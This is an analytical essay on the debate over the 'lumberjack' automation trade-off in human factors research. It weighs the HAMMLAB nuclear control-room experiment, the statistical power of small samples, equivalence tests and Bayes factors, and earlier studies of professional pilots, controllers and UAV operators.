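Skraaning and Jamieson answered that researchers would have no reason to run experiments if they could trust operators' opinions. They suggested that the operators might have rated automation poorly because it was new to them, they disliked automation in general, or the experimenters had influenced them. They also argued that the model does not predict how operators perceive their cooperation with automation or their own loss of familiarity with the process. They agreed with Loft, however, that it was noteworthy that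 operators found the more automated procedures challenging.

Preferring performance data is reasonable, since a designer cares more about whether crews isolate the valve than about whether they enjoyed the software. IPAQ also has a clear advantage over the ratings, because the experts wrote its answer key beforehand and an operator can't lower the score just by saying they dislike the software.

The argument that the model makes no prediction about perceptions is less convincing. The model doesn't mention ratings of parameter importance either, and researchers have to measure both awareness and being out of the loop indirectly. Jamieson and Skraaning accept agreement with experts about importance as a measure of awareness, but not reported difficulty as a measure of being out of the loop, even though they counted it as evidence for the model in their 2018 slides. Both sides use operators'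 ratings to measure workload, so neither can object to ratings in general.

### A margin that performance does not show

Loft gave a reason to take the ratings seriously even though performance didn't change. Skilled operators can keep their performance steady as the work gets harder, up to a limit, by deciding what to do first, accepting good-enough solutions and dropping tasks that can wait. In Loft's view, the HAMMLAB operators rated automation poorly because they could tell that more work or an unexpected event might take them past that limit.

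Suppose a crew can handle 100 units of demand. Dealing with the stuck valve takes 60 units after working with paper procedures and 75 after working with the most automated software. The crew succeeds both times, so its performance looks the same. If a second fault adds 30 units, the totals are 90 and 105, and the crew can no longer keep up after working with the automated software. The operators could have noticed the smaller margin before the researchers could measure any effect on performance.

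This interpretation is plausible, but the ratings don't establish it. The operators were rating difficulty they had already experienced, and the scale didn't measure how they would cope with more. They might also have reported a higher workload if automation had used up more of their capacity, but they did not. Loft could reply that people who adjust their methods to keep their workload steady will report a steady workload. The workload ratings would then be inconclusive too, and researchers would have to test the interpretation by increasing the demands on crews until performance begins to fail.

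### Reconciling the two results

The questionnaire scores and the operators' ratings contradict each other only if being out of the loop is the same thing as lacking situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning have complained that readers of the human factors literature can't tell whether being out of the loop causes a lack of situation awareness, results from it, is the same condition, or merely tends to occur with it.

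Automation may have given operators more time to think about the plant while making the procedure software harder to follow. An operator might then understand the relief system well and still not know which step the software had reached or why it had stopped. Endsley similarly argues that automation can free people's attention and improve their awareness at first, but that the benefit disappears when other tasks compete for that attention. She thought the HAMMLAB crews had no such tasks, so she would consider a rise in their awareness only weak evidence against the model.

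Skraaning and Jamieson called this description of the work grossly incorrect, because operators in their scenarios monitor the whole plant and deal with several problems at once. Their account of the scenario supports their objection, especially for the second and third phases. But it doesn't show how much attention these tasks took away from the procedure, and Endsley's explanation depends on attention.

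In other explanations, one of the results is misleading. The software may have taught operators which parameters mattered without making them better at following the plant. They may have lost track during the routine test and recovered before they filled in the questionnaire. Or their awareness may have improved, but they gave poor ratings because the software was new and awkward. Each explanation implies something different about what operators would know if researchers questioned them during the scenario.

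| Explanation | Knowledge of the plant's current state with more automation | Knowledge of what the software is doing | Ratings after longer practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moved from the procedure to the plant | Better | Worse | Still poor |
| The software gave hints about which parameters matter | No better, perhaps worse | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Crews lost track and recovered | Worse early, similar or better at the end | Worse early | Still poor |
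| The software was new and awkward | Better | No worse after practice | Improve |

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to question crews about the plant and the software at several points and record when each crew understood the fault. They could limit interruptions by stopping some runs early and others late, and asking all the questions at the stop. Each crew would then miss the rest of that scenario, so they would need more runs to measure how crews finish. Giving some crews several days of practice with the software would show whether its novelty caused the poor ratings.

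Researchers can collect several of these measures together with professional crews. *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Process Disturbances* reports a study in which researchers at Halden took eight crews through five scenarios over two or three days and collected data on their situation awareness, diagnoses and performance. A researcher can compare the crews' diagnoses with their answers to awareness questions to check whether an operator who knows that a valve is open also understands what is wrong with the plant.

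## What a null result from eight crews can show

When the procedure software did more of the work, the HAMMLAB crews were not measurably slower to respond to the stuck valve or measurably worse at handling it. Three conclusions are possible, and each goes further than the one before it:

1. The experiment detected no effect of automation on failure performance.
2. Any effect is too small to matter in a control room.
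3. Automation has no effect on failure performance.

The abstract of *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* goes only as far as the first, reporting that the expected effects on workload and failure performance "were not observed". The title suggests the third. Loft's summary of the authors' reply to their critics is closer to the second. He writes that they saw no logical reason to dismiss null findings as uninformative, particularly because they suspected the effects are trivially small outside the laboratory.

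No experiment can establish the third conclusion, because an effect of zero and a very small effect would produce nearly identical results. Changing a crew's procedure software probably alters its response time by at least a fraction of a second. Designers need to know whether the second conclusion is true. To support it, researchers have to decide how large an effect would matter and then show that the true effect is probably smaller. The results from eight crews support the first conclusion and make very large effects unlikely, but they don't show more than that.

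### How large an effect eight crews could reveal

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose researchers compare the manual setting with the most automated one. They subtract each crew's response time with paper from its time with automation, which gives eight differences, and then calculate

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √8)

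With eight crews, t has to be above 2.36 or below −2.36 to be significant at the 5% level, so the average difference has to be at least 0.84 standard deviations. A true difference of 0.84 would be significant only about half the time, because the observed average varies around the true one. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.15 standard deviations. This figure and those in the table are calculated from the number of crews and are not results from the articles.

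| True difference, in standard deviations of the paired differences | Chance that eight crews reveal it | Crews needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 199 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34 |
| 0.8 | About 50% | 15 |
| 1.15 | 80% | 8 |

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Eight crews would miss a medium effect about three times out of four. The published analysis compared all four settings at once. If scores vary equally in every setting, pooling that variation lowers the detectable effect from 1.15 to about 1.04.

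A textbook chapter, *How big a sample do I need*, shows the same problem with simulated samples. When the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, the averages of samples of 10 or 20 overlap considerably with the averages of samples with no effect. The two sets of averages separate almost completely only when each sample has 320 observations.

The length in seconds of a delay of 1.15 standard deviations depends on how consistent the crews were. If the differences had a standard deviation of 30 seconds when every scenario was equally hard, the smallest delay the experiment could reliably detect would be about 35 seconds. If unequal scenarios added another 40 seconds of variation, the standard deviation would rise to √(30² + 40²) = 50 seconds, and the smallest reliably detectable delay would rise to about 58 seconds.

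### The dispute over power

Wickens and colleagues argued that researchers who claim a null result must have enough statistical power to detect the effect and must report that power. Endsley called eight measurements per setting an extremely small number and accused Skraaning and Jamieson of arguing that power was unimportant. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had objected only to calculating "observed power" after an experiment and had nothing against calculating power before one.

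Observed power is the probability that a study would get a significant result if the true effect were the size the study found. It is about 50% when the p-value is exactly .05 and about 6% when the p-value is .78. Every clearly non-significant result therefore appears to come from a weak study, however many people took part. Replication Index, a blog on statistics in psychology, objects that observed power often gives misleading answers to the questions researchers want to ask. The blog considers this a stronger objection than the claim that observed power is useless just because it can be calculated from the p-value, which it does not accept. It treats the estimated effect and its standard error as the core information from a study.

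Skraaning and Jamieson are right to be wary of observed power. But their objection doesn't apply to the calculation that gives 1.15, because it uses only the number of crews and the type of test.

They also conceded that power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance. In *The Harder They Fall* they therefore reported a second analysis, which added equivalent data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments. Automation again had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and they reported a power of 0.94. In 2024 they complained that Endsley had ignored this second analysis.

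This is their best answer to the objection. Using more scenarios partly averages out the differences in difficulty between them, which makes the estimates more precise. But power always refers to an effect of a particular size, and they repeat the 0.94 in their 2024 rejoinder without giving an effect size. A paired comparison of eight crews already has 94% power if the true difference is about 1.5 standard deviations. The second analysis is good evidence that automation did little harm in these scenarios if the 0.94 refers to a small effect, but it adds much less if the effect is very large.

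Extra scenarios also can't fully replace extra crews. When software runs a procedure, some crews may lose track of the plant while others do not. If the same eight crews supplied more data, researchers would know more about those eight but would still have only eight examples of how crews react to automation.

### Crews and individual operators

The questionnaires gave the researchers more scores because each operator filled them in separately. The 63 in F(3,63) is consistent with 24 operators divided into three roles, or with 22 operators not divided by role, since (22 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 63. With 22 independent people, a paired comparison has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, little more than half the difference needed for the same power with eight crews. The experiment was therefore nominally much more sensitive to differences in what operators reported than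 in how crews performed.

But three members of one crew don't provide three independent measurements, because they face the same fault at the same moment and hear one another's comments. If the supervisor says a relief valve is stuck, all three know it. If their crew happens to get the easiest scenario in the most automated setting, all three may score better there for a reason unrelated to automation.

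How much this matters depends on r, the correlation between crewmates' changes in score from one setting to another. In crews of three, 24 operators provide about as much information as 24 / (1 + 2r) independent people. That is 24 people if r is 0, about 17 if it is 0.2, 12 if it is 0.5 and 8 if it is 1.

A rough correction divides each F value by 1 + 2r and bases the degrees of freedom on eight crews. The table shows the results for an r of 0.5, which is only an assumption. The F value of 9 for situation awareness is implied by the effect size of 0.30 for the steady upward trend.

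| Result | F with operators treated as independent | F if r = 0.5 | Approximate p if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness rose (trend) | 9 | 4.5 | .07 |
| Out-of-the-loop ratings got worse | 5.12 | 2.56 | .08 |
| Cooperation ratings got worse | 14.69 | 7.35 | Below .01 |

Under this assumption, the awareness result that Jamieson and Skraaning emphasize and the out-of-the-loop ratings that their critics emphasize both fall just short of significance. Only the decline in rated cooperation is still clearly significant. With a correlation of 0.2, the awareness trend would also remain significant, at about p = .04. The original data would show which assumption is closer to the truth. Researchers could use them to average the three operators' scores within each crew and analyse the eight averages, or to fit a multilevel model, which treats operators as members of crews.

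### The missing measure of routine performance

Wickens and colleagues argued that the HAMMLAB experiment could not fully evaluate the lumberjack effect because it did not measure routine performance. They are right about the trade-off. If crews did routine work faster with more automation and handled the stuck valve equally well, they gained speed with no measurable loss. If their routine work didn't improve either, the software may have changed their work too little for the model to predict much harm. The experiment cannot distinguish these two possibilities. It can still test the prediction that more automation makes crews worse at handling a fault, because that test doesn't require a measure of routine performance.

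Researchers could have measured routine work during the valve test at the start of each scenario by timing how long crews needed for the valves that worked. If the simulator logs from 2002 still exist, somebody could perhaps calculate those times now.

The FITNESS experiment measured both routine and failure performance, so it comes closer to testing the trade-off. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and their failure performance did not change detectably. But if the F value comes from six people who each used every setting, the experiment had 80% power only for differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller drop in failure performance.

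Finding a significant gain and a non-significant loss is also weak evidence that there was no loss. Suppose six people save 60 seconds in routine work, with a standard error of 20 seconds, and lose 40 seconds during a failure, with a standard error of 25. The t values are 3.0 and 1.6, and with six people t has to exceed 2.57, so only the gain is significant. But the best estimate is a trade-off, with a loss two-thirds as large as the gain. To conclude that people gain without a loss, researchers have to estimate the loss precisely.

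### Repeated faults and the order of the settings

Endsley doubted that a stuck relief valve still surprised the crews after the first of their four scenarios. Loft raised a related concern about most research on automation, including this experiment. People often miss the first failure but get better at detecting later ones, and only a handful of studies have examined how people respond to a single failure, even though people in many modern workplaces monitor automation that hardly ever fails.

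Skraaning and Jamieson replied that crews did not simply learn the solution and repeat it. Crews differed in whether they discovered that the block valve could isolate the fault, when they used it, and whether they used it again in later scenarios. Each scenario also had a different disturbance, which affected how quickly crews acted.

This shows that the task stayed difficult, but not that the fault stayed unexpected. A crew that has seen two relief valves stick will probably check the third carefully, whether the crew uses paper or software, but may still not know how to respond when it sticks. The lumberjack model's explanation depends partly on people checking a reliable system less over time. Four stuck valves in four scenarios would tend to reverse that habit and so reduce any difference between the settings.

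Having every crew use every setting made the experiment practical with only eight crews, but it also let the crews learn what kind of fault to expect. Researchers could avoid this by using only each crew's first scenario, but that would leave two crews for each of the four settings. Detecting a difference of 1.15 standard deviations of crews' scores between separate groups with 80% power requires 13 crews per group, or 26 for two settings and 52 for all four.

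Endsley also pointed out that eight crews could only partly balance the order of four settings. There are 24 possible orders, so at least 16 went unused. Order matters because crews may improve with practice. If most crews used the most automated software last, practice could hide a harmful effect of automation.

Researchers can prevent this without using all 24 orders. A Latin square uses four, arranged so that each setting comes once in each position, and eight crews can use each order twice. Skraaning and Jamieson had chosen the order at random for each crew. They cited a statistics textbook to show that this satisfies the assumptions of their design. They agreed that a Latin square would have been good practice, though with drawbacks of its own.

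Randomizing the order of the settings is as likely to favour automation as to count against it, but it doesn't guarantee balance in a single small experiment. With eight crews, the chance that the manual setting falls exactly twice in each of the four positions is only about 4%, and the chance that at least half of the crews start with it is about 11%. Researchers can check the actual orders and include them in the analysis, and Endsley complained that the article reported no such test. If crews improved with practice and the analysis did not allow for it, an effect of automation would usually be harder to detect.

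She also complained that the authors gave no performance trends, meaning the direction in which the averages moved, even if the changes were not significant. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that she was encouraging them to report speculative trends as systematic effects. They are right that a non-significant trend from eight crews is weak evidence, but publishing an estimate is different from claiming that the effect is real. Average delays of 2 seconds and 40 seconds could both be non-significant, and a designer would view them very differently. Later researchers also need such estimates to combine small experiments. The most useful figure would be the average difference between the manual and the most automated setting, with its confidence interval.

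### Equivalence tests and Bayes factors

Researchers use an ordinary significance test to check whether an effect differs from zero, and an equivalence test to check whether it is small enough to ignore. For an equivalence test, they first choose lower and upper bounds for effects too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, as PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing* explains, to see whether the effect is significantly above the lower bound and significantly below the upper bound. If both tests are significant, the effect is probably negligible.

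Choosing the bounds is probably the hardest part. PsyTeachR suggests using knowledge of the application, the smallest effects in earlier research, or the effect that an original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For a stuck relief valve, knowledge of the application seems best. Engineers could close the block valve 10, 20 or 30 seconds later in the simulator, see how much further the temperature falls and how much more coolant escapes, and decide which delay is unacceptable.

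Suppose eight crews are on average 4 seconds slower with the most automated software, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The standard error is 20/√8, or about 7.1 seconds, and an ordinary t-test finds no significant effect (t = 0.57, p = .59). The 90% confidence interval, which gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests, runs from −9 to +17 seconds. The researchers can conclude that the effect is negligible if a delay has to reach 20 seconds to matter, but not if 15 seconds matters, because the interval includes delays of up to 17 seconds. With 32 crews and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −2 to +10 seconds, and they could conclude that the effect is negligible under either standard.

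Eight crews can show equivalence only within wide bounds. Even if the average difference were zero, the 90% interval would extend 0.67 standard deviations in each direction. No result from eight crews could therefore rule out a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

Supporters of the lumberjack model can use a minimum-effect test to check whether an effect is larger than the smallest one that matters. This would suit them because a statistically significant decline in the laboratory may still be too small for a control-room designer to worry about. Murphy and Myors introduced the method to psychology researchers in 1999, and Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025) review it in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant*.

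Loft recommended Bayes factors for future experiments and for reanalysing the existing studies of experts. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the results are ten times as probable under "no effect" as under a specified alternative, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is 10. Loft cited a scale on which values above 3 are weak evidence, above 5 moderate and above 10 strong. Unlike an ordinary test, a Bayes factor can support the null hypothesis or show that the data hardly distinguish the two hypotheses.

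The invented crews show how much the alternative matters. To keep the calculation simple, treat the standard deviation of 20 seconds as known. The squared standard error is then 400/8 = 50. For an observed delay of 4 seconds, the Bayes factor for no delay against a delay of D seconds is

exp{[(4 − D)² − 4²] / (2 × 50)}

If the lumberjack model predicts a delay of 20 seconds, the likelihood ratio in favor of no delay is exp(2.4), or about 11, which is strong evidence for no delay. If the model predicts 10 seconds, the ratio is exp(0.2), or about 1.2, which is almost no evidence either way. Researchers normally weight a range of possible delays instead of testing a single one, but the result still depends on the range they choose.

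Skraaning and Jamieson called Bayesian methods a compelling alternative but feared replacing one broken method with another, because initial beliefs about the hypotheses can be highly subjective. Two researchers can calculate different Bayes factors from the same data. They can reduce the problem by publishing results for several alternative hypotheses, or by having the model's supporters state the predicted delay before anyone sees the data. An equivalence test requires a similar judgement about how long a delay must be to matter. A conventional test avoids that judgement only because it doesn't address whether an effect is small enough to ignore.

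### Who has to prove what

Endsley understood Skraaning and Jamieson to hold that whoever predicts an effect on human performance has to prove it, and that even a few contrary studies cast doubt on it. She replied that this would be true only if the lumberjack effect were deterministic. She took the model to mean only that operators are more likely to be out of the loop as automation increases. Because automation often works well and people often catch its mistakes, she expected a few studies to find no effect. She thought the laboratory research and accidents involving experienced operators had already met the burden of proof.

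She also listed conditions that might have protected the HAMMLAB crews. Earlier research, some of it her own, had found worse effects in tasks that require continuous control or queuing up work in advance. She thought working through a checklist was less likely to put operators out of the loop. The display might also have shown clearly what the software was doing. She claimed only that nobody could rule out either explanation.

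Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the model predicts a general effect of increasing automation, so its supporters cannot defend it by citing possible exceptions. They argued that supporters should either demonstrate the effect in realistic settings or change the model.

Endsley is right that individual exceptions don't refute a probabilistic claim. The 2014 meta-analysis included four studies in which failure performance didn't get worse, so its results never supported a claim that the effect always occurs. But a probabilistic claim still has to predict averages. If automation raised the proportion of crews that lose track of the plant from 10% to 30%, one crew that coped well wouldn't disprove the effect, and there would be about a 6% chance that all eight crews in a highly automated group kept track of the plant. A study with about 60 separate crews at each setting would have an 80%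 chance of detecting the difference. If several such studies found nothing, they would be strong evidence against the claim.

Evidence from null results can build up across studies, but how quickly depends on each study's power. If the effect is real and three independent studies each have 80% power, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. If each has only 23% power, as a study with eight crews does for a medium effect, the chance is 0.77³, or about 46%, so three such null results would hardly count against the model.

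A theory can legitimately include conditions such as display design if its supporters specify them beforehand. If Endsley expects little harm with a well-designed checklist and more with continuous control, researchers can compare the two, and finding no difference would count against her. If supporters mention such conditions only after an experiment finds no effect, no result could count against the model. Jamieson and Skraaning had already accused Kaber of setting a "remarkably high threshold" for rejecting levels of automation.

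They also thought their work faced unequal scrutiny. Their 2021 article on automation transparency, which came from the same experimental setting and used comparable methods, won the Jerome H. Ely award for an article in human factors, while three separate critiques attacked the 2019 article. This difference is partly reasonable, because low power is a more direct problem for a study that finds no effect. A small study with a significant result may exaggerate the size of the effect, but it did not miss it.

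Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2014 meta-analysis contained no warning against applying its predictions to complex work. Anyone who advises control-room designers to limit automation because of the lumberjack effect should have evidence that the effect occurs in control rooms, and a claim that the trade-off is absent there should rest on evidence that it is negligible. A designer with neither kind of evidence still has to choose a procedure system, and cannot treat the lack of a detected effect as a sign that more automation is safe.

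## Earlier and later studies with professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that other studies of complex work, like the HAMMLAB study, have mostly failed to find the trade-off. In their 2018 reply to Kaber, they singled out the four studies in the 2014 meta-analysis whose participants were not only students. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) had military personnel plan routes for uncrewed aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2007), had one person supervise four such aircraft at once. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested an aid that helps controllers find aircraft on conflicting paths. The fourth study was Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment with airline pilots.

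Jamieson and Skraaning copied the four studies' correlations into a table and added a row for the HAMMLAB experiment, which they had not yet published. A blank cell means the study has no result for that outcome.

| Study | Main task, automation working | Main task after a breakdown | Second task, automation working | Second task after a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
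| Calhoun and colleagues | −.816 | | 0 | | | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | | | | | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 1 | | | | | |
| HAMMLAB | 0 | | | | 0 | 1 |

Twelve of the fifteen entries are zero. Of the other three, only the pilots' better performance with more automation agrees with the lumberjack model. With more automation, Calhoun's participants did worse at routine work and the HAMMLAB operators' awareness rose, both the opposite of what the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the model in complex work.

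They added that leaving these studies out of the meta-analysis would presumably make it better at predicting simple laboratory work. The published values support this. Without the four studies, the average correlation rises from .51 to .66 for routine performance and changes from −.29 to −.40 for situation awareness. In the four studies alone, the average correlation for routine performance is only .05.

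The table contains much less evidence about failures. Half of the zeros come from the air traffic control study, the only one with any entry for performance after a breakdown. How much the zeros count against the model depends on how the meta-analysis produced them.

### How a study scores zero

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each study from least to most automated, then ranked them again by outcome. Two conditions shared an outcome rank unless the difference between their outcomes was statistically significant.

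Suppose participants need 50 seconds for a task with low automation, 47 with medium and 38 with high, and only the high condition differs significantly from the other two. From worst to best, the outcome ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The three conditions form three pairs. Low and medium are tied, while the other two pairs both show better performance with more automation. Kendall's tau is

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / √(pairs untied on automation × pairs untied on outcome)

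which gives (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2), or 0.816. The result would be the same if the high condition had taken 10 seconds instead of 38. Calhoun's −.816 is the mirror image, and would arise if one of three levels differed significantly from the other two in the direction of worse performance with more automation. Four levels that form two tied pairs produce the same number.

If no difference is significant, every pair is tied on outcome and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The meta-analysis entered a zero in these cases. This convention is reasonable, but it gives the same value to a study that was too small to detect an effect and one that measured the effect precisely and found it negligible.

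A small study will usually produce a tau of zero even if the effect is real. Suppose every participant in an experiment uses two levels of automation, and the higher level worsens performance when the automation fails by half a standard deviation. With only two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or 1.

| Participants | Chance of a significant decline | Average tau over many such studies |
|---|---|---|
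| 6 | 17% | −.17 |
| 20 | 56% | −.56 |
| 34 | 80% | −.80 |

The effect is identical in all three rows, so tau depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect. Professionals are harder to recruit than students, so an average tau near zero for professionals could mean that automation affects them less, or that fewer of them took part. Conversely, a tau of 1 or −1 in the laboratory studies shows that the differences were significant but not that they were large.

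Jamieson and Skraaning said they had lingering questions about whether the ranking method supports conclusions about performance, workload or awareness, but they used it for their own row of the table. The 1 for situation awareness in that row is probably too high. With four settings, tau reaches 1 only if no two settings are tied, so all six pairwise differences would normally have to be significant. The overall test was borderline, and a footnote to the table cites only the upward trend across the settings. If the manual setting had differed from the other three and those three had been tied, tau would have been .71.

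### Who took part

Jamieson and Skraaning's argument is about experts at work, so it matters whether the participants were experts in the task they performed. The numbers for the first and third studies come from Endsley's 2024 commentary.

| Study | Participants | Experts in the task? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | 6 military personnel | No | Levels of automation for planning routes |
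| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 students, officer trainees and active-duty military personnel | Partly | Four versions of a scheduling aid |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 20 air traffic controllers | Yes | Working with and without a conflict aid |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Airline pilots | Yes | Two kinds of aid, and no aid |

The meta-analysis counted all but the first of these as studies of experts. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists Cummings and Mitchell's participants as active-duty military personnel, but the original article describes a mixed group that included undergraduate and graduate students. Cummings and Mitchell recruited people with experience of uncrewed aircraft, the military or flying. None could have been an expert in the job they were tested on, because it was futuristic and they learned it in 90 to 120 minutes. That leaves two studies of experts, one of controllers and one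 of pilots.

### The studies of uncrewed aircraft

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, four uncrewed aircraft flew themselves on a mission to destroy air defences. The operator kept the aircraft on schedule, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and made sure that each one armed and fired its weapons within a set period. Cummings and Mitchell automated only the help with scheduling and weapons, and kept the automation of flying and navigation constant. This avoids much of the difficulty of ranking whole work situations, since each version added to the one before:

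- The manual version listed targets and times in a text table.
- The passive version put the same information on a coloured timeline.
- The active version also marked periods when the operator would have too much to do, and suggested which target to reschedule.
- The super-active version had the timeline but not the suggestions, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action. It gave up to 30 seconds' notice.

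The last two are hard to rank strictly because the active version gave planning advice that the super-active one did not, but the super-active version had far more authority over what the aircraft did.

When there was little to do, participants used much the same strategies at every level of automation. When they had the active version and could ask other agencies for more time, they became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. With the super-active version, they showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to go along with automation instead of checking it. This resembles the complacency in the lumberjack model, but the super-active version also produced the best performance on several measures.

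Endsley points out that only three people used each version. She reads the results as supporting the model, because performance was worse with the highest level of automation (p = .07), particularly when participants often had to change the plan. Since .07 is above .05, a result like this becomes a zero in the meta-analysis. With three people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three standard deviations, so a zero was likely whether or not automation did any harm.

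Calhoun's study had six participants. According to Endsley, they responded more slowly at higher levels of automation when the automation was unreliable (p = .16), and the researchers attributed the lack of significance to the small sample. Jamieson and Skraaning's table has no entry for this result because the meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns as failures. The −.816 in the table must come from another measure or comparison, since only significant differences have nonzero values.

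Neither study is good evidence about experts, because military personnel who have just learned a task are more like the students in the laboratory studies than like licensed control-room operators.

### The controllers and the pilots

Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers. The simulation followed a proposed future system in which controllers share decisions with pilots, so some of the rules were new to the participants.

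Endsley's account of Metzger and Parasuraman's results is hard to reconcile with the six zeros in their row of the table. She reports that controllers did significantly better with the aid in normal situations (p = .01) and tended to do better without it when it was unreliable (p = .14). She also says that Metzger and Parasuraman did not measure situation awareness, although the table has a zero for it.

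The way the meta-analysis combined results could explain both discrepancies. It merged all of a study's measures of an outcome into one ranking, so measures that did not change could hide a significant gain on another. If the gain in normal situations alone had determined the entry for routine performance, that entry would be 1, and the average for the four studies would be .30 instead of .05. The meta-analysis also treated certain errors, such as failing to respond to a critical situation because the automation gave no warning, as indirect signs of lost awareness. A missed conflict could therefore count as a result for awareness even though nobody had asked the controllers what they knew.

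Metzger and Parasuraman thought the worse performance with the unreliable aid mattered in practice, even though the difference was not statistically significant. Controllers always used the unreliable aid last, so practice should have improved their performance with it. Fatigue could have had the opposite effect.

One advantage of this experiment over the HAMMLAB study is that the failure could still surprise the controllers. Loft lists it among the few that examine how people respond to a single failure, whereas the HAMMLAB crews dealt with a stuck valve in every scenario. But the experiment only compared having the aid with not having it, so it can show that relying on an aid has a drawback, but not that a more powerful aid has a greater one.

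Sarter and Schroeder's experiment compared two degrees of automation for pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Some pilots had a status display, which described the icing, and others had a command display, which recommended a response. The two displays fall on either side of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, which the meta-analysis considered critical. When the information was accurate, pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots with no aid. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially those with the command display.

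The experiment found the trade-off that the lumberjack model predicts in professional pilots, and the 2014 meta-analysis cites it in its introduction as an example of the full trade-off. But the meta-analysis's results table gives the study only a 1 for routine performance and leaves the entry for performance under automation failure blank, presumably because an aid that gives wrong information has not broken down completely. Jamieson and Skraaning copied both the 1 and the blank.

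Neither side has a good reason to leave that cell blank now. Wickens and colleagues said in their 2020 critique that a procedure system that suggests a wrong step would be a proper test. A command display that recommends the wrong action fails in the same way. Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy of automation failures includes misleading decision support, and the icing experiment is the only one of the four that meets all their criteria for complex work.

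One experiment on icing does not establish a general rule, and following bad advice is different from taking over a task after the automation stops. Pilots who follow a wrong recommendation may know the aircraft's speed and height but have no better information about the ice. The result therefore supports the prediction that more automation worsens performance when it fails more than it supports the explanation that operators lose track of what is going on. Still, experts performed significantly worse with more automation when its advice was wrong, so published studies do not show that the trade-off is absent from complex work.

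### What the trends add

Endsley's three p-values, .16, .07 and .14, all come from results in the direction she expects. Fisher's method is a rough way to combine them. It multiplies the sum of their natural logarithms by −2, which gives 12.9. If automation had no effect in any of the three studies, a total at least this high would occur about 4% of the time, so the results can be fairly convincing together even though none is convincing alone.

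The calculation assumes that nobody chose the p-values for being low. Each study measured several things, and Endsley was arguing for one side. If each study had three independent measures and she had quoted the lowest p-value from each, a total this high would occur about 28% of the time by chance. The three results also differ in subject, since two are about unreliable automation and the one from Cummings and Mitchell is about performance with a frequently changing plan.

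Endsley also dismissed the HAMMLAB result because eight crews were too few, and trends from groups of three or six people deserve at least as much caution. Only one of the three trends comes from experts, so together they provide little evidence about whether the effect occurs in professional work.

### Eight teams with paper and computerized procedures

Converse's 1995 experiment, which found fewer errors with computerized procedures, also used professionals. Her report, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, tested a version of the Halden software used in the HAMMLAB study, with eight teams of licensed operators with seven to 18 years of experience. In each team, a senior operator found and read the procedures, and a reactor operator worked the controls.

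The teams ran a one-ninth scale model of a pressurized water reactor at North Carolina State University. The model used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel and freon instead of water. After four hours of training, the teams raised and lowered the reactor's power with both paper procedures and COPMA-II. They then dealt with two accidents, a small coolant leak and a broken tube in a steam generator, using paper for one and COPMA-II for the other.

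| Measure | Changing the reactor's power | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | No difference | About half as many with COPMA-II |
| Time to start responding | No difference | Slower with COPMA-II |
| Workload ratings | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

In these accidents, as with the stuck valve at HAMMLAB, the plant had a fault but the procedure software was working. In the coolant leak, the time to start responding ran from the beginning of the leak to the first attempt to shut down the reactor. The lumberjack model would lead a designer to worry about a delay there, although operators may simply have needed longer to find the right procedure on the screen. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report considers the lower number of errors more important than the delay, because errors usually matter more to recovery. The error count is doubtful, however, because it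 included looking ahead in the paper procedures as an error.

The experiment bears only partly on degree of automation. It compared paper with one computerized system, so the teams switched to a screen at the same time as they gained automation. The automation was also modest. COPMA-II could monitor chosen values, alert the operators and send commands to the plant, but according to the report, the reactor operator controlled the plant manually on the senior operator's instructions. The software never failed, so the experiment cannot show what happens when operators rely on it and it is wrong.

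In an earlier test of the original COPMA, operators worked more slowly with the software than with paper. The researchers suspected that some teams were being unusually cautious or were double-checking values that the software was already monitoring. Such caution would be the opposite of complacency. It would protect a crew against a software error, but it would also use up most of the time the software saved. However, the software was new to these teams, and the lumberjack model predicts that people check less after a long period without problems.

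### Tests since 2020

A direct test would have professionals use at least two degrees of automation and then deal with a failure. Few if any experiments published since 2020 seem to have done this in process control, air traffic control, aviation or shipping. In 2024, Loft described the evidence from experts in realistic tasks as a handful of studies, citing Calhoun's, Metzger and Parasuraman's, and the HAMMLAB experiment as examples. Endsley discussed the same studies that year, along with Cummings and Mitchell's. Neither Loft nor Endsley described a newer experiment of this kind.

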